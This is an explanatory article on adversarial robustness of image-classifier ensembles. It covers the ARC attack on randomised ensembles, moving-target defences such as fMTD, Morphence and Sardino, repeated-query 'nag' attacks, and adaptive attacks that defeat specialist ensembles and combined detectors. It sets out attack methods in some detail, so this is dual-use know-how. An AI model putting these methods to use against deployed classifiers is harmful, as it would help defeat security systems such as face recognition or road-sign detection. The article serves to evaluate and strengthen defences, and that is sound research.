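*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) independently reported defeating BAT. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the attack used in that paper averaged the members' class probabilities instead of their losses. This would address the imbalance, because the probability of the true label cannot fall below zero. Once a member is thoroughly fooled, it has little influence on the gradient, and the attack can focus on the other member.

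### Taking the members in turn

The attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed is called ARC, for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers". It takes the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to answer. For each member, it computes the distance ζ from the input to the boundary and the unit step g that leads there most directly. It then adds a multiple of g to the current perturbation δ and rescales the result to the full limit:

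δ_new = γ(δ + βg)

Here γ does the rescaling. For the first member there is nothing to add to, so ARC takes a full step towards its boundary. For a later member whose boundary is within reach, it uses

β = ε/(ε − ζ) · |ζ − a| + ρ

where a is the distance that δ has already covered towards this boundary and ρ is a small constant, set to 0.05ε. This β is large enough to ensure that the new perturbation fools the member. ARC keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

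In the example above, ARC begins with a full step towards A's boundary, which reduces expected accuracy to 50%. That step has moved the input 0.5 away from B's boundary, so a is −0.5 and β is 10 × 1.4 + 0.05 = 14.05. The new perturbation points almost straight at B's boundary and fools B but no longer fools A. Expected accuracy is still 50%, so ARC keeps the new perturbation. No permitted perturbation could reduce expected accuracy further.

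Building on the previous step helps when one perturbation can fool both members. Suppose the boundaries are each 0.7 away, in directions 60 degrees apart. The first step again fools A, and it also covers 0.5 of the 0.7 to B's boundary. β is now only about 0.72, and the combined perturbation advances 0.91 towards A's boundary and 0.81 towards B's. This fools both members and reduces expected accuracy to zero.

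Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear members and two classes, meaning that if every member is right on the original input and some permitted perturbation would lower expected accuracy, ARC finds such a perturbation. It may not find the most harmful one, so the accuracy measured with ARC is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

To attack neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation around the current input. It estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and moves the input towards the nearest one. After going through all the members, it makes new approximations and repeats the process, running 20 rounds in the CIFAR-10 tests. Estimating all the distances is slow when there are many classes, but checking only four candidate boundaries made the evaluation more than 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without weakening the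 attack.

### Results under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested BAT ensembles of five standard network types on CIFAR-10. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2.

| Network | Norm | Single network, PGD | BAT ensemble, averaged PGD | BAT ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | ℓ∞ | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| ResNet-20 | ℓ2 | 62.43 | 69.21 | 55.44 |
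| MobileNetV1 | ℓ∞ | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| MobileNetV1 | ℓ2 | 66.39 | 67.92 | 59.43 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2 | 66.08 | 66.96 | 59.20 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 69.16 | 70.16 | 65.88 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ℓ∞ | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ℓ2 | 69.91 | 71.48 | 62.95 |

In every row, the ensemble looks better than the single network under averaged PGD and worse under ARC. The same happened on the datasets CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

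The comparison is slightly unfair to the ensembles because the single networks faced ordinary PGD, which is a little weaker than ARC. An appendix gives the single networks' accuracy under ARC for one network type per dataset. On CIFAR-10, a single ResNet-20 scores 42.36% under the ℓ∞ limit, which shrinks the ensemble's deficit from five points to less than two. Under the ℓ2 limit, it scores 61.13%, still well above the ensemble's 55.44%.

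On SVHN with the ℓ∞ limit, the order reverses, and the ensemble scores 52.01% under ARC against the single network's 49.01%. But ARC must have overrated this ensemble too, by at least two points. Its second member fails on every picture and its first on more than half, and by the lower bound on the risk of a random ensemble, no mixture of two such members can score above 50%.

ARC also changes the best choice of probabilities. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's sweeps, the ensemble was most robust when it always used the first member, which makes the second useless.

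Other training schemes try to give the members different weaknesses, so that perturbations made for one do not transfer to the rest. Their designers did not intend random selection, but an operator can use it with any ensemble. DVERGE, for example, trains members to rely on different fragile features of the picture. Each of three DVERGE networks kept an accuracy of about 87% on perturbations made for the others, but perturbations made for the network itself defeated it completely. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the random ensemble had an accuracy of 43.36% under averaged PGD, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, but only 14.88% under ARC.

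TRS, which trains members to have smooth outputs and dissimilar gradients, also did much worse under ARC. Dissimilar gradients can lower transferability, but they are also more likely to cancel when an attacker averages them. Such training can therefore raise a random ensemble's measured robustness partly by weakening the test.

The gap was smaller when every member was individually robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks from different random starting parameters, each with an ℓ2 robust accuracy of about 62%. ARC was still the stronger attack, but accuracy rose with the size of the ensemble under both attacks, by less than three points with all eight members.

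### What better training recovered

The following year, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE as a replacement for BAT. BARRE trains each new member on attacks that also target that member, so it does not end up undefended like BAT's second member. Dbouk and Shanbhag also strengthened ARC by visiting the members in random order, which lowered the measured accuracy of their ensembles by another 0.7 to 1.5 points.

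The next table gives CIFAR-10 results under this stronger attack, again in per cent with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18. The three options in each table row need the same number of arithmetic operations per query.

| Network | Operations per query | Single network | Independently trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 81 million | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
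| MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

With the same computation per query, BARRE gains 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single network, and 2.8 to 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. Training the members independently is alone enough to achieve more than half of the improvement in every case, so most of it seems to come simply from having several robust members.

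These ensembles also compare well with larger single networks. Five MobileNetV1 networks trained with BARRE reach 49.91%, slightly more than a single ResNet-18, which needs about 3.5 times as many operations per query. But the operator has to train five networks and keep them all in memory. The ensemble is also slightly less accurate on unperturbed images, at 79.55% against 80.96%.

Averaged PGD overrates these ensembles by only two to four points, compared with 20 for the ResNet-20 BAT ensemble. BARRE uses a form of averaged PGD during training. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with ARC instead, the ensemble resisted attacks on its training images better but was much more vulnerable to attacks on new ones.

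Members chosen for a fixed ensemble may not suit a random one. Zhang and colleagues' method, MRBoost, trains members so that their combined scores leave a wide margin between the true class and its closest rival. With MobileNetV1, the fifth member had a robust accuracy of 33.40%, compared with 46.22% for the first. A weak member matters less when the members' scores are added together, but a random ensemble sometimes relies on its weakest member alone. The best sampling probabilities for this ensemble were 0.25 for each of the first four members and zero for the fifth.

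BARRE's best CIFAR-10 result, 52.13%, is slightly below the mean of 53.44% that Bunzel found in 2026 for 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the same limit, and 23 points below the best of them. This gap is weak evidence about random selection itself, because the leading models are much larger than ResNet-18 and usually train on a lot of additional data. The attacks also differ. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which is still a standard reference for new evaluation methods such as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). The leaderboard's rules also exclude models that make random choices at prediction time.

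A fairer test would be to draw at random among several networks as strong as the leaderboard's best and attack the resulting ensemble with ARC. Published results of this kind are hard to find. Researchers are still proposing new random ensembles, as in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, but the main ARC results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from small and medium-sized networks. It is therefore unknown whether a gain of three to five points would hold for a 75% model.

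## Replacing members over time, and attackers who ask again

Robust accuracy counts each test image once, so it doesn't account for attackers who choose which images to send or send the same one repeatedly, as many real attackers can. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that such an attacker may not need to perturb anything, and that no fixed model, random or not, can resist one. He therefore wants models that keep changing after deployment, and several groups have tried to build them by replacing ensemble members over time.

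### One mistake, repeated

The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends that input over and over. If the classifier errs on a share r of ordinary inputs, the first mistake takes 1/r queries on average. An attacker with m queries can spend the rest repeating it, which gives an error rate of

(m − 1/r)/m

Goodfellow's example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02 and an attacker with 10,000 queries. The mistake turns up after about 50 queries and the other 9,950 repeat it, so the formula gives 99.50%. (He prints 99.51%, which presumably counts the first mistake as well.)

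Adversarial training does not help because it usually leaves the error rate on ordinary inputs unchanged or raises it. A certificate does not help either, since it proves only that nearby inputs get the same label, which may be wrong. Better accuracy only delays the attacker. To keep the error rate at 5% over 10,000 queries, r would have to be about 0.0001, and a longer deployment would need an even lower value.

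How practical the attack is depends on what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails. Goodfellow contrasts face recognition at a guarded entrance, where a rejected visitor risks arrest, with a detector of faked images, where an attacker can upload images from anonymous accounts until one passes.

A random ensemble makes the attack less effective, because each repeat of an input x produces an error only with probability rₓ, the total probability of the members that misclassify x. The attacker has to send each candidate several times to estimate rₓ, and decide when to stop looking for one with a higher error rate. But if the true class is not the most likely answer for some input, rₓ is above 1/2 there, and the attacker can settle on that input. With five equally likely members, a picture that three of them misclassify gives an error rate of 60% for as long as the ensemble is in use, and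 a picture that all five misclassify brings the rate back to 100%.

Goodfellow gives a toy example of a model that does change: a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer when one is repeated. An attacker then can't reuse a mistake, and the error rate is at most r. He doesn't propose this for real use, since two people may honestly ask about the same email, and an attacker can add a little noise to each copy. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect 10,000 different mistakes offline and send each one once. Goodfellow hopes for a model that changes so unpredictably that even full knowledge of it soon goes out of date.

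### How often the members would have to change

Suppose a replacement makes every mistake the attacker has found useless, so that the search starts again from nothing. This is the best case for the defender. Suppose also that each pool of members answers Q queries before the operator replaces it, and gives the same answer to the same input until then. If all the queries come from the attacker, the expected error rate is

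1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^Q)/(rQ)

For r = 0.02, this gives the following values.

| Queries per pool (Q) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 57.5% |
| 50 | 37.7% |
| 10 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.0% |

Replacement is effective only if a pool's life is short compared with the 50 queries that the search takes. Honest users' queries also count towards that life, so if the attacker sends one query in a hundred, a pool that lasts 1,000 queries gives them only ten attempts, and 10.4% of their queries cause errors. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, which is one reason Goodfellow suggests limiting how many queries each user can make.

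The last row is too optimistic because the procedure for making new members is fixed. If the operator uses the same random procedure to make a fresh pool for every query, the probability of each label for a given input never changes. The system is then a random ensemble with a very large number of possible members. Let τ(x) be the share of possible pools that misclassify x. An attacker who keeps sending x gets a long-run error rate of τ(x), no matter how often the operator replaces the pool. If some input fools most of the pools that the procedure can produce, replacing the pool won't stop an attacker who finds that input.

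This also applies to adversarial examples, so the key measure in any test of these schemes is how often examples that fool the old members also fool the new ones.

### fMTD: different members in every car

A carmaker usually installs the same network in every car of a model. An attacker can buy one car, extract the network and design road-sign stickers that mislead all the others. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, propose that each car make its own networks after leaving the factory. They call the scheme fMTD, for "fork moving target defence". They regard MTDeep as a weak form of the idea, because its few members never change and the attacker knows them all.

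The car makes a new member, or fork, by copying the factory network and adding random noise to every parameter. The noise for each matrix of parameters is drawn uniformly between w times the smallest value in the matrix and w times the largest, with w = 0.2 by default. The car then retrains the copy until its accuracy on held-out images has not improved for five passes through the training data. Retraining took 12 or 13 passes, compared with 22 to 44 for a network trained from scratch.

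By default, twenty forks vote on each image. If they disagree, that is a warning sign, and the car can ask the driver. New forks can replace the oldest ones whenever the computer is idle, for example while an electric car charges overnight.

Making twenty forks for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. Running all twenty on every image also takes a lot of computation, so the car can run them one at a time and stop once enough agree, which made prediction up to five times faster.

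Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the factory network and the training data and knows the method fully, but doesn't have the random numbers generated in a particular car. They tested fMTD with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The attack always fooled the factory network, but the same examples fooled a newly trained network 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 7.2% on German road signs and 17.3% on CIFAR-10. Against twenty voting forks, up to 98% of attacks failed on CIFAR-10 and on the road signs.

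The attacker in this test was not adaptive, because the examples came from the factory network alone. Under the researchers' own assumptions, someone with the training data and the method could make their own twenty forks and search for a perturbation that fools most of them.

The type of attack also favoured the defence. With the settings the researchers used, the C&W attack gains nothing by altering the picture further once the factory network's classification has changed, so the picture ends up just across the decision boundary. A fork with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. When the researchers allowed larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, the examples fooled a new network more often. They also attribute the MNIST forks' weaker results to the larger perturbations in that test.

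Another problem with gradual replacement is that an attack can keep working after a swap. If a car replaces one of its 20 forks at a time, the other 19 votes stay the same, so a sticker that works today will probably work after the next swap.

### Morphence: a pool that expires

Morphence replaces all the members of its pool at the same time. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes both the original scheme and an improved version. Each pool has ten members, all derived from one base network. It expires after 1,000 queries and is replaced by a pool prepared in advance.

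To build a replacement member, the operator copies the base network and adds random noise to its parameters. The operator then retrains each copy on a differently transformed version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted, to make the members less alike. If a copy doesn't recover almost all of the base network's accuracy, the operator starts again with less noise. Five of the ten members on MNIST, and eight or nine on CIFAR-10, then also receive adversarial training. In the original Morphence, the most confident member answers each query. Morphence-2.0 adds a detector that sends suspicious inputs to the adversarially trained members and other inputs to the remaining members.

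The main cost is constant training. Amich and colleagues require that the K pools in reserve last longer than it takes to make one more:

K · Q · (time per query) > (time to make a pool)

This guarantees that a new pool is ready before the reserve runs out, but the reserve can still shrink. In the long run, each pool has to last as long as the next one takes to make, unless the operator trains several at once. If a service answers a query every 10 milliseconds and a pool takes ten minutes to make, each pool has to serve 60,000 queries, which the table above shows is far too many to stop a repeated mistake.

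The researchers used four attacks. Three of them (a one-step gradient attack, PGD and C&W) had white-box access to the base network, but not to the pools. The fourth, SPSA, queried the deployed system and estimated gradients from its outputs. The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The Morphence columns are for nine adversarially trained members, and the last one is for the stricter of two detector settings.

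| Attack | Undefended base network | Adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.63 | 75.37 | 82.65 | 79.44 |
| One-step | 19.98 | 36.62 | 38.78 | 46.82 |
| PGD | 10.13 | 14.47 | 10.28 | 52.04 |
| C&W | 1.25 | 1.34 | 40.91 | 44.67 |
| SPSA | 38.96 | 59.08 | 62.83 | 75.13 |

Against PGD, the original Morphence did no better than the undefended network, although the attacker had never seen any of its pools. Examples made for the base network transferred to members derived from it. According to Amich and colleagues, the system sent almost all of these images to members without adversarial training. Morphence-2.0 improves on this by sending more of them to the adversarially trained members, so the improvement isn't evidence that replacing members helps. The C&W attack did much worse, as it did against fMTD, probably for the same reason.

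The accuracy figures under SPSA look too high. The perturbation limit was 0.3, which is about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Even the undefended network kept 38.96% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 10.13% under PGD, so SPSA clearly missed most of the adversarial examples.

None of the four attackers was adaptive. An attacker who knows how the noise is distributed can make several similar pools and look for a perturbation that fools as many of them as possible. This is expectation over transformation with whole pools as the random draws. Amich and colleagues argue that the random noise would make a given pool hard to reproduce, even for an attacker who knows the whole method, but this attack doesn't require that pool.

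### What a new pool takes away from the attacker

To measure the effect of replacement directly, Amich and colleagues also ran SPSA against the first pool only and sent the examples that fooled it to the next four pools. About 87% of these examples stopped working on MNIST, but only about 21% did on CIFAR-10, where an attacker would on average keep about four in five working examples after a replacement.

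The MNIST result is better for the defence, but it may rest on few examples, because about 98% of the images withstood SPSA in the first place. It is also less reassuring against an attacker who has saved several examples, since the repeated-mistake attack needs only one that still works. If each survives a replacement with probability 0.13, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty survives is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%.

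The new CIFAR-10 pools seem to differ from the old ones no more than the members of one pool differ from each other. In a separate test on small pools without adversarial training, an SPSA example that fooled one CIFAR-10 member also fooled another member of the same pool 78% of the time, and a member of the next pool 79% of the time. Since all the members come from the same base network and the same images, a new pool is mostly another sample from the same family. Retraining on transformed images lowered the rate within a pool only from 84% to 78%.

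Some designs focus more on what the attacker knows than on whether adversarial examples transfer between models. For example, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes periodically updating a pool of networks that detect falsified measurements, so that an attacker's knowledge of their parameters becomes outdated. But outdated parameters are still useful to an attacker if the examples made with them transfer to the updated pool.

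More varied members would lower τ(x). Song and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch resisted nearly 100% of their MNIST attacks, clearly more than the forks did, but took up to four times as long to train. Even these networks share their training data and architecture with the factory network.

### Sardino: new members for every frame

When retraining takes 45 minutes, an attacker has plenty of time to copy an ensemble and attack it. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports that an attacker who has stolen a fixed ensemble can fool it 52% of the time. To prevent this, *Sardino* replaces the ensemble for every camera frame.

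Sardino does this without retraining. The designers train a HyperNet, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. At run time, the car feeds it random numbers and gets a new road-sign classifier in 0.1 milliseconds, about 1.35 million times faster than fMTD makes a fork. One part of the HyperNet turns the random numbers into a short code for each layer of the classifier, and other parts expand these codes into parameters.

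The designers train the HyperNet to make classifiers that are accurate on clean images, vary in their parameters and resist adversarial examples. At the same time, they train an attack network to produce perturbations that fool the classifiers, so the HyperNet has to learn to make classifiers that resist these perturbations.

The time available to run the members now limits how many Sardino can use. If the car processes ten frames a second, finding the signs in a frame takes 40 milliseconds and there are two signs, each sign gets (100 − 40)/2 = 30 milliseconds. Sardino predicts from the load on the graphics processor how many members it can make and run in that time, and uses that many. The members vote, and if too few agree, a person decides.

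Song and colleagues assume an attacker who must steal the current ensemble before building an attack, and generating a new ensemble for every frame leaves almost no time for this. But the HyperNet stays the same. An attacker who can copy the ensemble from the car's memory may also be able to copy the HyperNet, and could then generate thousands of ensembles without time pressure and search for a perturbation that fools most of them.

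Sardino is close to the last row of the table, where each pool answers one query. Its long-run security against such an attacker depends on τ(x), the share of the HyperNet's possible ensembles that a single input x can fool. Speed does not change this share, though a well-trained HyperNet might keep it low.

### Attackers who only need to succeed once

Repetition helps in another way when a single success is enough. Suppose an altered picture has a 20% chance of fooling a random ensemble each time the attacker sends it. The chance that all of ten independent attempts fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

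1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

For example, in the two-member ensemble of Pinot and colleagues, the second member has no defence and answers with probability 0.2. An attacker who targets only that member has at least a 20% chance of success on each query. ARC measures the damage from one query per picture, so it does not count what the attacker gains by repeating the query.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains by repeating a query the "Nag Factor", after the way children keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each independent draw, it labels it correctly on all N attempts with probability p^N. A version that makes its random choices once and keeps them is either always right on that input or always wrong, so asking again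 changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, the two versions are equally accurate on the first attempt, but with more attempts, the random version's chance of being right every time can only fall.

The researchers tested this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into separate predictions. In every setting, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the attacker made more attempts, even with the usual 100 copies per prediction. The attacker only had to resubmit the same image and check the label. The test did not involve ensembles with changing members, but the same arithmetic applies to any defence that makes a new random draw for each attempt.

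This seems to contradict Goodfellow, who considers fixed models the easier target, but the two attackers have different goals. Suppose each of 100 altered pictures has a 20% chance of fooling an ensemble that is redrawn at random for each query. If the operator instead drew once and kept the result, on average 20 of the pictures would always work and 80 never would. An attacker who needs one particular picture to pass, such as a photograph of their own face, succeeds 20% of the time against the fixed ensemble and 89% of the time within ten attempts against the random one. An attacker who can use any of the pictures finds one that works against the fixed ensemble after about five attempts and can then reuse it every time. Against the random ensemble, a reused picture still works only 20% of the time.

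Replacing members from time to time is a compromise between the two. It may stop a picture that fooled the old members from working, but it also gives a picture that failed another chance. Giving every car its own forks has the same drawback, because a sticker left on a road sign has a new chance of working with each car that passes. If 2% of attacks succeed against fMTD's voting forks, the chance that at least one of 50 cars misreads the sign could be as high as 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. It would be lower if a few stickers fooled most cars and the rest fooled none.

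Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and they tested what defences lose without it. Against PGD, fixed and random smoothing were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more noisy copies. But another defence, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model, was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise each time and 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the fully random version. The variation may have made the defence more robust, or it may only have disrupted an attack that relies on consistent gradients.

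Attackers can also use repetition to learn about a random defence before they attack it. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* on an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each using half of the input's features. The ensemble answered at random, with probabilities set by the members' votes. If 80% of the members classified an input as legitimate, the ensemble returned "legitimate" 80% of the time. The attacker sent probes, noted which ones the ensemble accepted, and built attacks from those.

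Across five datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements of people and bots, the random answers reduced the attack's success rate by 22.9% on average. The researchers then had the attacker send each probe five times and keep only those the ensemble accepted every time. A probe with a 50% chance of acceptance passes this filter only 3% of the time, while one with a 95% chance passes 77% of the time, so the attacker builds on inputs that most members accept.

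This raised the success rate by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against a similar ensemble without randomness, but the attacker needed five times as many probes.

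## Choosing members to suit the input

A random ensemble is right only when the member it draws is right. An operator who could tell from the input which member to trust would do better. Researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s, before adversarial examples were a concern, because solving it also improves ordinary accuracy. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, estimated each classifier's accuracy in a small region around the input and combined the classifiers using these estimates.

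This approach is called dynamic classifier selection when it picks one member and dynamic ensemble selection when it picks several. *FedDES* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The selector finds the k labelled examples most similar to the input, scores each member on these neighbours, and lets the best-scoring members answer.

*BPE* (2026) defines two common rules for the last step. Under KNORA-Eliminate, only members that classify all k neighbours correctly may vote. Under KNORA-Union, each member gets one vote for every neighbour it classifies correctly. If members A, B and C classify 7, 6 and 5 of 7 neighbours correctly, only A votes under KNORA-Eliminate, while under KNORA-Union they get 7, 6 and 5 votes.

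Both rules assume that a classifier that succeeds on similar samples will also succeed on the new one, which *DRES* (2025) calls the key assumption of dynamic ensemble selection. This is reasonable for ordinary inputs, since a network that classifies other slanted sevens correctly will probably classify the next one correctly.

Adversarial examples break this assumption almost by definition. The altered picture usually has much the same neighbours as the original, and a member fooled by the picture still classifies those neighbours correctly. If a perturbation fools only A, A's score stays at 7 out of 7, and KNORA-Eliminate returns A's wrong answer. KNORA-Union survives this attack by 11 votes to 7, but a perturbation that fools both A and B defeats it by 13 to 5, and neither attack can be detected from the scores.

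Other selectors judge the members by their current outputs. Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *META-DES.Oracle*, call the choice of criterion the key issue in the field. *DaWin* (2024) tests picking the member whose class probabilities have the lowest entropy, meaning they are the most concentrated on a few classes. It aims to improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, not security. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) uses the most accurate model unless the second most accurate one gives a considerably more robust prediction. *Two is Better than One* (2025) adds members until their combined prediction seems robust enough, which makes it a kind of cascade. Criteria like these can react to an attack, but the operator may have to run every member to apply them. *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (2026) points out that this matters when computation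 is limited.

### What a secure selector has to do

The argument that selection protects against attack has three premises:

1. Whatever permitted perturbation the attacker uses, at least one member still classifies the input correctly.
2. The selector picks such a member when it receives an adversarial example.
3. It still does so when the attacker has designed the perturbation to mislead the selector too.

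Each premise is stronger than the one before. Write s for the member that the selector picks for x + δ. The ensemble withstands every attack on x only if

fₛ(x + δ) = y for every permitted δ

where s may change with δ.

Suppose an ensemble of two members is attacked on 100 pictures. On 30 of them, some perturbation fools both members, so no selector can help. On the other 70, every perturbation leaves at least one member right, so a perfect selector would give a robust accuracy of 70%. Picking a member by coin toss would give the right answer at least half the time on these 70, for an expected accuracy of at least 35%. But if, on 50 of the 70, the attacker can find a perturbation that fools one member and also makes the selector pick that member, robust accuracy falls to 20%, which is worse than the coin toss.

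Whenever at least one of an ensemble's M members classifies a picture correctly, picking a member uniformly at random gives the correct answer with probability at least 1/M. A selector that chooses members based on the input has no such guarantee, and an attacker who finds a mistake can repeat it, as with any fixed classifier.

A selector can miss the right member even without an attack. *Online local pool generation for dynamic* (2018) discusses pools built so that at least one member is right on each training example. Selection may still fail because the pool is built using the whole training set, while the selector uses only a few neighbours of the input.

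### Specialists that vote only where they apply

In 2017, Abbasi and Gagné proposed an ensemble meant to make the first premise true by giving its members different classes to learn. He et al., who later defeated it, call it specialists+1. It has one generalist, trained on all K classes, and 2K specialists, each trained on only some of them.

The designers first attack a network and record which wrong classes it returns for each true class. If the network mostly labels altered 3s as 5 or 8, one specialist learns only 5 and 8, and another learns the remaining eight digits, including 3. The second specialist can't mistake a 3 for an 8 because it has no class 8. Repeating this for all ten digits gives 20 specialists.

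Each digit is covered by exactly one specialist in every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all 11 agree on a digit, the ensemble returns it. Otherwise all 21 members vote, and the system can reject the picture as adversarial if the winning class has too small a share of the votes. Abbasi and Gagné found that adversarial examples from static attackers lowered this share.

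An adaptive attacker can use the same rule to work out which members to fool. He and colleagues chose a random target class t for each picture and looked for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

Here J is a penalty that falls as member Fⱼ gets closer to predicting t, and c sets the balance between fooling the members and keeping the change small. The sum includes only the members that can vote for class t, since the attacker can ignore the other ten specialists.

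He and colleagues drew 100 MNIST digits at random and attacked those that the system classified correctly. Every attack succeeded, and all the applicable members agreed on the wrong digit, so the ensemble gave its mistake the highest possible confidence. The mean ℓ2 distortion was 2.50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This is 81.2% more than a single network needed, but the altered digits were still easy to read. The comparison may overstate the ensemble's advantage, because the single-network figure seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong class, which is easier than producing a chosen one.

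The defence was weakest against attacks whose target was a class often confused with the true digit, which is where its designers had expected it to be strongest. The mean distortion was only 1.86 in the 33 attacks where the random target happened to be such a class. The voting rule may partly explain this. The specialist that can't mistake a 3 for an 8 doesn't have 8 among its classes, so the ensemble can return an 8 without that specialist's vote.

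Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) revised the scheme in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, pointing out that an attack that fools the generalist would also make it activate the wrong specialists. Their ensemble instead checks whether any class has received every vote it could get. If so, it averages the probabilities of the members that know this class. If not, it averages all M members, which keeps the confidence in any class below about 0.5 + 1/(2M), or 0.524 for 21 members. The system rejects pictures with a confidence of 0.5 or less.

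In the white-box test, an iterative gradient attack fooled this ensemble on 13.63% of MNIST digits, compared with 48.62% for five ordinary networks and 66.84% for one. But that attack took only ten steps, and the other two attacks took two steps each. The gradient that Abbasi and colleagues analyse only pushes the ensemble away from the true class, which tends to scatter the members' votes across different wrong classes. The attack by He and colleagues avoided this by pushing all the applicable members towards the same wrong class.

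Abbasi and colleagues also ran a stronger attack, but without access to the ensemble's parameters. They built a second specialists ensemble and made C&W examples against it from 100 MNIST digits. The original ensemble accepted 26% of these, although some were so distorted that they might mislead a person too. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the defence either misclassified the picture or rejected a correct classification 21.25% of the time, compared with 12.11% for a single network.

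### Low transfer does not rule out a shared perturbation

He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial examples that were not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues' detector is a network trained to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector is a network trained for the same task, but it takes its input from a classifier's inner layers instead of from the picture. Feinman and colleagues' detector checks whether the values in the classifier's last hidden layer are typical of ordinary pictures. The combined system flags a picture if any of the three detectors does.

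The next table shows how often CIFAR-10 examples made to fool one detector also fooled the others.

| Made to fool | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues blame this transfer for the combination's weakness. In the bottom row, the other two detectors still catch about four in five of the examples made to fool Feinman's. But when He and colleagues attacked all three detectors together, they evaded the whole system with a mean distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a classifier with no detector.

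Transfer rates are therefore weak evidence about the first premise. They measure how often a perturbation made for one member happens to fool another, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for a perturbation that fools them all.

### When the most confident member is wrong

Many selectors use the member with the highest confidence. Suppose there are two classes and three members. Two members are right, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.85, and the third is wrong, with a confidence of 0.95. Such a selector picks the third member and gets the wrong answer, but a majority vote is right by two to one. Averaging the members' probabilities also works, because the right class gets (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.57.

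The first row of the table shows this case. The second reverses it, with two members wrong at 0.60 and one right at 0.90. In the third, the two wrong members are more confident.

| Members | Most confident member | Majority | Average for the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 0.80, right 0.85, wrong 0.95 | Wrong | Right | 0.57 (right) |
| Wrong 0.60, wrong 0.60, right 0.90 | Right | Wrong | 0.57 (right) |
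| Wrong 0.80, wrong 0.80, right 0.95 | Right | Wrong | 0.45 (wrong) |

Picking the most confident member beats both of the other rules only in the last row, where most members are wrong but the one correct member is more confident than they are. This can happen with ordinary inputs, since a network may well be less confident about a picture unlike those it was trained on.

It is less likely under PGD. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the member gives to the right class. A member wrong with confidence 0.60 has a loss of 0.92, and one wrong with confidence 0.95 has a loss of 3.00. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it tends to make fooled members very confident. In the second row, a few more steps might raise the two wrong members from 0.60 to 0.95, and the selector would then pick one of them, even if the attacker didn't know there was a selector.

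When the C&W attack is set to stop just past the decision boundary, the members it fools give wrong answers with low confidence. A selector based on confidence will therefore look much better in a test that uses this attack.

### Choosing the least uncertain of ten members

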